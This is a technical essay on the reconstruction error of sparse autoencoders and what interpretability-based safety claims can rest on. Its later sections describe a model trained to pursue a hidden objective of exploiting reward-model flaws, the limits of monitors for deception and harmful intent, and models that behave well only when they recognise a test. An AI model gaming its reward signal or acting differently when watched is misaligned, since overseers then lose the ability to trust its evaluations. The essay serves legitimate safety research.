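The 10% shortfall in the length of Gemma Scope reconstructions is about what a well-scaled SAE with the same error would have, so it isn't evidence that shrinkage persists in JumpReLU SAEs. When a reconstruction is scaled to minimise squared error, the residual is on average perpendicular to it, which makes the reconstruction shorter than the original. If the residual accounts for 20% of the original's squared length, the reconstruction's length is √0.8, or about 89%, of the original's.

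Dead latents can make a scaling curve flatten early. If 10% of latents are dead at a width of 100,000 and 90% at a width of a million, the larger SAE has only 11% more live latents. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents when they took no steps to prevent them, and they cite an SAE with 34 million latents of which only 12 million were alive. Their own methods reduced the share to 7% at 16 million latents, but a scaling law with a floor still fit their results better, so dead latents are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

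Too little training has a similar effect. On GPT-4, the number of tokens an SAE needed to converge grew roughly as width to the power 0.65. An SAE 64 times wider therefore needs about 15 times as many tokens, and training every width on the same number of tokens would leave the widest SAEs furthest from the lowest error they could reach. Gao and colleagues mostly trained to convergence but could not do so for their best 16-million-latent SAE.

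Even a fully trained SAE can be stuck in a poor solution or have learned the wrong directions. The earlier test of a stronger solver suggests that the amortisation gap accounts for little of the residual on Gemma. The SAE may still have learned the wrong directions, or its dictionary may be optimal for its objective but leave out some meaningful features, as Dorrell's condition allows.

### Telling the causes apart

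The table gives the expected effect of each change on the residual when the other three stay fixed.

| Cause | More latents | More active latents | More training data | Better encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare features | Slow fall, no floor | Little change | Falls, especially on text where the features are common | Little change |
| Curved feature of d dimensions | Falls as $N^{-2/d}$ with one active latent | Falls to zero once enough can be active together | Little change | Little change |
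| Dense component, few dimensions | No change once learned | Sharp fall | Little change | Little change |
| Dense component, many dimensions | Almost flat | Slow fall | Little change | Little change |
| Interference from computation | Almost flat | Slow fall | Little change | Little change |
| Onion representation | Little change | Falls as smaller scales get latents | Little change | Falls if a threshold removed small values |
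| L1 shrinkage | Flat | Falls only if λ falls too | No change | Disappears after refitting the values |
| Dead latents or too little training | Flat, unless plotted against live latents | Little change | Falls if training was too short | Little change |
| Wrong directions | Varies | Falls if L0 was too low | Little change | Little change |

Fitting failures are the easiest cause to test, and ruling them out makes the other results easier to interpret. Researchers could train SAEs at five or more widths, keeping k fixed and increasing the number of tokens with width. They could then plot error against the number of live latents and refit the latent values on each support. If the curve still bends, they could repeat the run at several values of k. A sharp drop in error at some k would suggest a few dense or curved variables, while a gradual decline would suggest many dimensions.

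Rare features, curves and noise should also leave residuals of different shapes. Gerasimov and colleagues used a suitable test in a simulation where SAEs recovered 80 features reliably but not the other 20, which lay in one plane. They took activations that contained exactly one of the 20 and subtracted the contributions of the reliably recovered features. The remainders clustered around the missing directions, and replacing the unstable dictionary columns with the cluster centres partly recovered those directions. On a real network, tight clusters would suggest missing sparse features, a continuous arc would suggest a curved one, and a shapeless cloud would suggest noise or interference. But researchers wouldn't know which activations contain only one missing feature, and sums of several could also form a shapeless cloud.

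Distinguishing interference from other dense activity probably requires changing the network. Researchers could train networks of different widths on the same text and compare their residuals at the same ratio of active latents to dimensions. Interference should shrink in the wider networks, which have more neurons for the same computations, while a dense variable that the network uses, such as a token's position, should remain.

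## How the residual affects the model's output

FVU counts all squared error equally, but the later layers of a network respond more strongly to some directions than to others. A small residual can therefore change a language model's predictions much more than a large one.

### Size and influence

Suppose activations vary along two perpendicular directions, with variance 99 along the first and 1 along the second, and later layers use only the second. An SAE that reconstructs only the first direction has an FVU of 0.01 but loses all the variation that affects the output, while one that reconstructs only the second has an FVU of 0.99 and leaves the output unchanged.

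The usual measure of a change in output is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Let P be the model's original probabilities for the next token and Q its probabilities after an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. For a small residual r,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} F\, r,$$

where the n × n matrix F describes how strongly the probabilities respond to each direction on that input. Squared error is $r^{\top}r$, so the two measures always agree on which of two residuals is worse only if F treats all directions alike.

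This approximation can fail for larger residuals. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, turned activations in an early layer of GPT-2 Small towards random directions and found that the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. *Activation Plateaus* (2025) describes a similar pattern between the activations of two real inputs, where the output can stay almost constant for most of the way and then change suddenly.

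Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that networks computing in superposition have to suppress small amounts of interference. An error spread thinly over many features should then do little harm, while one of the same length concentrated on a few should affect the output more. If they are right, the harm a residual does might help show whether it consists of missing features or diffuse noise.

### Loss recovered

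To measure the effect of a residual, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers and compare the outputs. Many report the increase in cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. For example, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports an SAE that raised the loss of GPT-2 Small from 3.139 to 3.284, so the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token fell by about 13.5%.

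KL divergence can reveal changes in the model's output that don't affect the loss. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1. If the reconstruction swaps the probabilities of the wrong tokens, the loss stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats.

Papers often convert the loss into a percentage called *loss recovered*:

$$\frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

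The baseline is the loss after a more drastic replacement, such as setting the activation to zero or to its average over the dataset. The choice of baseline affects the result because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. With a baseline loss of 10.8, the loss from guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the SAE above recovers 98% of the loss. With a baseline of 4, the same SAE would recover only 83%.

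This also makes scores hard to compare across parts of a network. Removing the output of one block may raise the loss only slightly, while removing the whole activation at a layer can ruin the model's predictions. An SAE that adds 0.145 to the loss would score 27.5% if removing the block added 0.2, although its effect on the loss is the same as before. The absolute increase in loss is easier to interpret.

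### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. He replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with either an SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions increased the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. Shrinkage didn't explain the gap, and neither did errors accumulating across tokens, since the gap remained when he replaced the activation at only one token in each text. He concluded that SAEs make systematic errors and that lower reconstruction error might not make them more faithful to the model.

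His random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, however, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In the approximation above, a random error with mean squared length ε² produces an average KL divergence of

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(F)}{n} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(F\Sigma)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

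The first expression is for errors spread evenly over all directions, and the second is for errors with the same covariance Σ as the activations. Suppose a tenth of the dimensions carry 90% of the variance, and the output responds equally to those dimensions and not at all to the rest. An evenly spread error has 10% of its squared length in those dimensions, while an error with covariance Σ has 90%, so it does nine times as much harm. A gap as large as Gurnee's could therefore appear even if SAE errors were no worse than ordinary variation in the activations.

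Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 Small was much less sensitive to changes in evenly spread directions than in covariance-matched ones, though they didn't test SAE errors. They also reported that moving an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving it towards a matched random one, which seemed to support their idea about concentrated errors.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found a flaw in that comparison. Moving from one activation towards another also subtracts part of the original, which itself has a large effect. They instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, either real ones or random ones with matching covariance, and scaled it to the length of the SAE error. With these baselines, the gap Gurnee found mostly disappeared. At layer 6, SAE errors changed the output by nearly the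 same amount as the covariance-matched baseline, but the results varied considerably between layers.

This removes the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. An SAE that kept the most influential parts of each activation should leave a residual that does less harm than ordinary variation of the same size, but the SAE errors at layer 6 weren't less harmful. This fits the earlier loss test by Engels and colleagues, in which both parts of the residual affected the loss about as much as their size would suggest.

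The comparison also makes it less likely that output effects can reveal what the residual is made of. Differences between real activations should consist of features if anything does, yet they changed the output by almost the same amount as random vectors with the same covariance. The average effect of a residual made of missing features could therefore be hard to distinguish from that of dense noise. A stricter control would use random vectors with the same covariance as the SAE's errors, to test whether the errors' exact values matter beyond the directions they tend to occupy.

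### Training on the output

If squared error is a poor guide to influence, researchers can train the SAE on the output instead. Braun and colleagues compared three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 Small, all with an L1 penalty. The ordinary kind minimises reconstruction error. The end-to-end kind ignores reconstruction and minimises the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the SAE. The third kind also tries to match the activations $x^{(k)}$ at later layers. For an SAE at layer ℓ of a network with L layers, its loss is

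$$\mathrm{KL} + \phi\,\|z\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1}\big\|\hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)}\big\|_2^2,$$

where φ and β set the weights of the last two terms.

With the same number of active latents, both end-to-end kinds raised the model's loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. Three SAEs at layer 6 with similar effects on the loss show how many latents this saves:

| Training objective | Active latents | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
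|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

SAEs trained only to match the model's output can leave a large residual. At layer 10, one such SAE's reconstructions averaged only 15% of the length of the original activations, excluding the first token of each text. The residual must then contain at least 72% of the activations' squared length, even if the reconstructions point in exactly the right direction, yet the model's loss rose by only 0.131. The increase was small because later blocks rescale their input before using it, which largely cancels a change in overall length.

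Matching the output doesn't ensure that the SAE has found the right features. The SAEs trained only on the output produced very different activations at later layers, so the network may have computed similar predictions in a different way. Their latents also changed considerably between random seeds, unlike those of the other two kinds. Evidently many dictionaries can produce nearly the same output, so training only on the output makes the dictionary less identifiable. The third kind kept most of the improvement and stayed close to the original activations at later layers, but took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as an ordinary SAE.

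Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along the directions of inactive latents and measured how much the output changed. Latents from end-to-end SAEs had no stronger effect than those from ordinary SAEs, and latents trained only on the output had the weakest effect. They suspect that these latents are spread more evenly over all directions. They also note that comparing SAEs with the same L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at a given L0.

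### A direction with little effect

Braun and colleagues found an example of latents spent on variance that hardly matters. They made a two-dimensional map of the latent directions from two layer-10 SAEs, an ordinary one and one trained on the output and later layers. One cluster contained 593 latents from the ordinary SAE and only two from the other. These latents had no obvious shared meaning, but they all pointed partly away from the first principal component.

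This component is almost exactly the direction of the extreme activations at the first token of each text. The SAE trained on the output and later layers reproduced it almost perfectly at that token (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly at other positions (0.262). To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers replaced the component's value at every later position with its value from an unrelated text. The average KL divergence was only 0.01, lower than for any other of the first 30 principal components.

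The exact value of this component therefore has little effect after the first token, but an ordinary SAE has to reproduce it to keep its squared error low. The 593 latents may still be useful, since each points only partly along this direction and some have clear meanings. The test left the first token unchanged, and the component may matter more there.

### Little variance, large effect

An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the opposite, using a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, the method averages how a small change in an activation affects the final-layer activation at the same and later positions, over many texts:

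$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Here h is the activation, and t and t′ are token positions. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. The paper calls the set of sparse nonnegative sums of these directions the J-space.

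The researchers split vectors that represent concepts into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vectors' variance, but swapping it changed the model's answer in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

This remainder is the part of a concept vector that a few token directions don't describe. It is not an SAE residual, and an SAE might reconstruct much of it well. The paper places most of the model's features outside the J-space. The researchers also chose the J-space directions for their average effect on the model's output, so it is less surprising that the J-space component has a large effect on the model's answers than it would be for an arbitrary component with 6% of the variance.

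A component's influence also depends on the task, so one that rarely changes one kind of answer may still be important for another. With its J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

### Error nodes in circuits

Researchers also use SAEs to find circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. A circuit made only of latents would leave out whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds each SAE's residual as an extra unit, called an error node. The SAE's reconstruction plus the error node equals the original activation exactly.

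They studied how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. For "The teacher", for example, the score m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". To measure a node's importance, they estimate how much m would change if the node took its value from "The teachers" instead. They then keep the most important nodes as the circuit C, set all others to their average values, and compute

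$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. The formula has the same form as loss recovered, so it depends on the baseline in the same way.

The SAE circuits explained most of the model's performance with fewer than 100 nodes, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. This comparison is biased towards the SAE circuits, because one error node is a whole vector and can carry much more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore also removed the error nodes. The SAEs left only 1 to 15% of the variance unexplained, but removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be. The residual stream is the running total to which every block adds its output, and is unrelated to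 the SAE's residual. Removing the error nodes for attention and feedforward blocks did less damage, probably because each affects only one addition to that total.

However, removing just a few important latents left the model unable to do the task, even with every error node in place. The residual thus contains something the model needs, but it doesn't duplicate the latents' information about the subject.

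### Replacement scores

Transcoders approximate a feedforward layer with a wider layer in which few units are active (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024). A transcoder's error is therefore its error in predicting the layer's output from its input, rather than in reconstructing a single activation as a sparse autoencoder does.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, compared per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer language model. Each latent in a per-layer transcoder predicts only the output of its own layer, while a latent in a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to every later feedforward layer. When the largest cross-layer transcoder replaced all the feedforward layers, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, where the original model was more than 80% confident in its prediction.

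To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back so that the output is exactly right, then draw a graph of how strongly each node affects the others. They take the absolute value of every connection and scale the connections into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

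Every path traced back from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error node, which has no inputs. The *replacement score* is the share of path weight that reaches the prompt. In example graphs for one prompt, the score was 0.37 with per-layer transcoders and 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, each with 10 million latents.

With the cross-layer transcoder, 39% of the path weight came from error nodes, although the average reconstruction error was only about 11.5%. The first figure is higher partly because errors can enter a path at every step. If 20% of the input to each node comes from errors, 64% of the weight is free of errors after two steps and 41% after four. The score also ignores signs, so two large contributions from errors count in full even if they cancel.

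Path length may also explain most of the difference between the two transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues report a second measure, completeness, which is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. It was almost the same for both, at 0.78 for the per-layer transcoders and 0.80 for the cross-layer one. On another example prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ and $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$, which are close to the replacement scores. A cross-layer transcoder can therefore have a much higher replacement score without being much more accurate at each step. Its shorter paths may also skip steps that the original network takes.

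Adding the errors back guarantees that the output matches the original model's for that prompt, but the mechanism may still differ. The errors stay fixed when a researcher changes a latent, whereas a matching change in the original network would alter them. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

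Error nodes sometimes hide the mechanism completely. One prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware but disguised the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated the latents related to refusal. This didn't surprise them, because the transcoder was likely to predict the model's activity poorly on a prompt so unlike typical text.

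## What safety claims can rest on

People who use SAE latents as evidence about a model's safety make several different claims, and each needs something different from the SAE. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. At the lowest, some decoder can detect the feature in the activation. At the highest, an account of the feature predicts what the network does in cases the account wasn't fitted to. Five kinds of claim cover most safety uses:

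| Claim | Identifiability it needs | Residual it needs | Evidence that can stand in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concept is present | One latent must track the concept on inputs like these | Can be large | The text itself, or labelled examples |
| A concept is absent | The latent must be active whenever the concept is present | Too small to hold the concept on these inputs | A measured miss rate on known examples |
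| The list of relevant concepts is complete | True-feature identifiability for the whole dictionary | Nothing that affects the behaviour in question | Audits of models with planted behaviours |
| A monitor will keep working | Run-to-run identifiability of directions and codes, if the SAE is retrained | Must not hold the concept on new data | New labelled tests after every change |
| Changing a latent works for the stated reason | The latent's direction must match the true feature | Must not carry the concept by another route | Control interventions, or changes to the input |

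### A concept is present

Suppose a latent labelled "deception" is active while a model writes a reply. A researcher can conclude that the activation contains something related to deception if that latent is reliable, even if the rest of the dictionary is wrong and the residual is large.

A latent's label, however well it describes the text that most activates the latent, is weak evidence of what the latent detects until someone tests it on new text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a latent that picked out Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". (AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Shi and colleagues recount an older experiment by Tolga Bolukbasi and others, in which people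 looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated a direction in the language model BERT. They found a pattern for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences.

Detecting a rare concept requires a very precise latent. If a concept occurs on one token in a million and its latent is wrongly active on one token in a thousand, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms for each real case. That may be acceptable if a person or another model reads every flagged passage, but not if each alarm is treated as a finding without further checks.

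*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) bases a general case for SAEs on this kind of checking. The paper observes that SAEs have mostly done worse than simpler methods at detecting or steering towards concepts researchers chose in advance, but have done better when researchers used them to discover concepts. In one example, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or prompting a language model did.

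Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the headlines for that concept directly and discard the latent. An unreliable latent wastes some time but doesn't make the conclusion wrong. The same method, applied to the human preference data used to train chatbots, showed that raters often preferred toxic responses. The check has to use new data, because the search picks the best of many latents. Testing 10,000 useless latents at the 5% significance level would produce about 500 apparent discoveries.

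This argument works only for concepts that some latent has suggested. Peng, Movva and colleagues also acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts the more important problem. Known concepts often are more important in safety, since a company that monitors for bioweapons requests knows what it is looking for.

### Finding a hidden objective

The best-known test of SAEs for discovering safety problems is an auditing game that Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first taught a language model about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's responses during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited flaws that training had never rewarded it for exploiting, so it seemed to have acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models.

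Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective, using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find it.

The result supports a claim that something is present in the model. The teams could confirm that claim without the SAE, because the training documents described the flaws and the flaws appeared in the model's behaviour. The result is weaker evidence that SAEs were necessary, since the successful teams also had the training data, and in a follow-up study, ordinary semantic search over that data was a good baseline. A company auditing its own model would normally have the data too.

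The game also can't show how far to trust an audit that finds nothing. It used only one model, which had a hidden objective, so it couldn't measure how often auditors would report an objective that wasn't there or miss a subtler one. Measuring these rates takes many models, including some with no hidden objective. *AuditBench* (2026) is a step towards this, evaluating auditing techniques on a set of models with hidden behaviours.

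### A concept is absent

If the "deception" latent doesn't activate, either the concept is absent or the SAE has missed it. SAEs miss concepts in several ways, including absorption, which kept the "starts with S" latent from activating on the word "short". A latent can also be narrower than its label. Kantamneni and colleagues found a "living room" latent that detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the text into French, the latent didn't activate on the phrase at all, and its AUC fell to 0.64.

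A latent can have the right direction and still fail to activate when its feature is present. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 simulation by Bal in which an SAE had recovered the directions of 22 features with a cosine similarity above 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, two of the matching latents never activated when their feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a damaged SAE.

The concept may also have no latent and lie entirely in the residual. Low reconstruction error seems to rule this out, but for rare features it doesn't. Take a feature that is active on one token in a million and accounts for 5% of the average squared length of an activation when it is active. Measured from the mean activation, its share of the total variance is about

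$$10^{-6} \times 0.05 = 5 \times 10^{-8}.$$

An SAE with an FVU of 1%, far better than most, leaves 200,000 times as much variance unexplained as this feature accounts for. It could miss the feature completely, along with 199,999 others like it that are active on different tokens. The FVU alone would show that the SAE had captured some of the feature only if it were below 5 × 10⁻⁸. The widest Gemma Scope SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B has an FVU of about 0.22, more than four million times that threshold.

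Testing on more relevant text helps, but the residual could still contain the whole feature. If researchers collect text in which the feature is active on 10% of tokens, its share of the variance rises to about 0.5%, which is half of what an FVU of 1% leaves unexplained. Checking individual tokens has the same limitation. Where the feature is active, it makes up 5% of the activation's squared length, so a residual of 20% could contain all of it without looking unusual.

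Theory offers little reassurance, because the recovery principle described earlier guarantees recovery of a feature only if that feature is common compared with everything the dictionary has missed. If the unknown constant were 1, the guarantee would cover this feature only if all the missing features together were active less than once per million tokens.

A claim of absence therefore has to rest on a measured miss rate. If a detector catches all of 3,000 known examples, its miss rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, at least for examples of the same kind. The miss rate also determines how much to conclude from silence. Suppose that, before looking, a researcher gives a 10% chance that a transcript contains a certain kind of deception. If the detector catches 80% of such cases and never raises a false alarm, its silence lowers the chance to

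$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%.$$

That is useful evidence, but far from proof, and the FVU doesn't appear in the calculation.

Nobody has thousands of natural examples of the concepts that matter most. Researchers can train models to deceive and use those as positive examples, but a model that learned deception some other way might represent it differently. Supervised probes have the same problem, and a low score from a linear probe doesn't show that a feature is absent either, since a nonlinear decoder may still recover it. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, gives this as one reason for the title of his 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He can imagine interpretability showing that a model is misaligned, but thinks that failing to find misalignment is weak evidence that there is none.

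### A complete list of concepts

A claim to have listed every relevant concept is also a claim that there are no others. It requires true-feature identifiability for the whole dictionary, because a list of merged or split latents can leave out the category that matters. It also requires that the residual have no effect on the behaviour in question.

No SAE on a language model comes close to capturing all of the model's features. Wider SAEs keep finding information that narrower ones missed. Adly Templeton and others trained dictionaries of up to 33.5 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and, according to Shi and colleagues, expected them to fall orders of magnitude short of all the model's features. Those dictionaries included latents for deception, power-seeking and dangerous content, but finding these doesn't show that there are no others.

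Some people still defend near-complete coverage as a goal. One commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* proposes a way to avoid having to prove that the residual contains no deception. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden there.

This is better than trying to inspect the residual, but current tools are far from making it practical. Even the largest cross-layer transcoder described earlier changed the model's most likely next token on half of the test prompts. According to a reply in the same discussion, existing explanations account for 20 to 50% of the small parts of a model that they cover.

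A second reply is that a reconstruction made of labelled latents may not be fully understood. The latents' exact values can carry information that isn't in the labels, and the latents may not mean quite what people think. For example, the values of sixty active latents, each recorded to one part in 256, can alone carry 480 bits. Deleting the residual therefore doesn't remove the need for correct codes.

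Another commenter thinks a complete list is unnecessary. They argue that a nearly aligned model will either help its developers align its successors or deceive them, so interpretability only has to show whether deception is rising or falling from one model to the next. That trend is easier to measure than the total amount of deception, provided the measure misses about the same share each time. But the share may change if each new model comes with a new SAE.

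### Monitors on unfamiliar data

A monitor has to work on inputs that its designers haven't seen. SAE latents might suit this purpose because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data than one that uses all the coordinates of an activation.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in 2025 on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and trained their probes on 4,046 prompts. A further 3,850 prompts came from other sources and included harmful requests disguised in new ways and harmless requests that looked harmful.

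A linear probe on the activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the missing information was in the residual. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the AUC by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, where the share of misranked pairs rose from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. A developer who had tested only on familiar prompts would have concluded that the residual hardly mattered.

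The result is weaker evidence about whether the latents match the network's features, because harmful intent may not be one of the model's own concepts. The label depends partly on what the people labelling the prompts consider harmful, and a linear probe can combine many weak signals into a category that no single feature represents. If so, even a perfect SAE might do badly with only a few latents. Smith and colleagues consider both this explanation and a faulty dictionary, and suspect a mixture of causes.

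SAEs were more useful for checking the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts was a question mark detector, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar cues before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probes as well.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader test with 113 classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. For each task, a simulated user chose whichever of several methods did best on validation data, first without SAE probes as an option and then with them. This avoids the common bias of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test set.

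With plentiful data, the user chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour SAEs:

- **Little data.** They used as few as two training examples.
- **Unbalanced data.** As few as 5% of the examples belonged to one class.
- **Wrong labels.** They flipped up to half of the labels.
- **Shifted data.** On eight tasks, they changed the language or style of the test examples.

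SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these settings, and on shifted data they often did worse than logistic regression.

An apparent success also shrank against a stronger baseline. When SAE probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, they beat probes on the last token in 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. But when the baseline could also draw on the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. Newer SAE designs didn't do significantly better than older ones, although they reconstruct activations more accurately. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

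In a few cases, a latent was accurate even where the dataset's labels were wrong. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, but its output conflicted with many labels in a standard grammar dataset. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, a vote among three language models marked about a quarter of the labels as wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. Researchers could also have found the errors using logistic regression, though, because the sentences where its predictions differed from the labels were mostly ungrammatical too.

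Smith and colleagues don't regard any one of these results as decisive. But they found similar results for unlearning and steering, and in a comparison by Apollo Research, linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Their team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority. They still expect SAEs to be useful for investigating surprising behaviour, which agrees with the case for using SAEs for discovery.

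### After retraining

Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for high-stakes uses such as steering and oversight. But if a company tests a monitor's SAE on labelled data and then keeps that SAE fixed, it doesn't matter that another random seed would have produced different latents. If the company retrains the SAE, it can no longer assume that a latent with the same label is active on the same inputs. Both the directions and the codes have to carry over, and in Nelson and colleagues' experiment on Pythia-160M, the codes carried over only partly.

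Keeping the SAE fixed while the language model continues to train is also risky, because the model's activations may drift from those the SAE was trained on. Whether developers retrain the SAE or keep it fixed, a new test on labelled examples provides more direct evidence than the similarity of two dictionaries. This is easier with a linear probe, which developers can retrain on the same examples with little compute.

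### Changing a latent for the stated reason

If researchers suppress a latent and the model's behaviour changes, they have shown that the latent's direction can affect behaviour. To claim that the behaviour changed because the model lost a particular concept, they also have to show that the direction represents that concept and little else. The latent doesn't have to be identifiable across training runs, since the experiment concerns one direction in one model. But the direction has to be close to the true feature, and the residual must not also carry the concept.

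*Sparse Feature Circuits* provides a successful example. A classifier on Pythia-70M had learned to predict people's professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person read the descriptions of 67 important latents and switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. According to Shi and colleagues, accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Switching off the same number of random latents left it at 24.4%, so the choice of latents mattered. But deleting gendered words from the text also does well on this task, so the result doesn't show that an SAE was needed.

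Across many concepts, steering with latents compares poorly with simpler methods. Shi and colleagues describe a 500-concept benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and others that scores each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the user's instruction and including the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, adding the difference between two average activations scored 0.239, and SAE latents scored 0.165. Much of the problem was finding the right latent, since later work that chose latents with labelled examples brought SAEs much closer to finetuning, though still below prompting.

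### Evidence in system cards

In the reports that accompany its new models, called system cards, Anthropic has used SAE latents mainly to study evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that latents related to evaluation, including one labelled "AI safety", became more active during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes suppressing such representations in scenarios designed to tempt the model and in longer simulated conversations. Suppressing some of them made the model misbehave more often.

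If suppressing a latent labelled "AI safety" makes a model misbehave more, the model may have behaved well before because it knew it was being tested. But the latent might also represent the model's concern for safety, and suppressing it could then cause misbehaviour even in a model that didn't know it was being tested. Suppressing unrelated latents by the same amount would rule out general damage, but not this second explanation. A better control would make the scenarios more realistic without intervening on the activations. If the model misbehaves more there too, the test-awareness explanation becomes much stronger.

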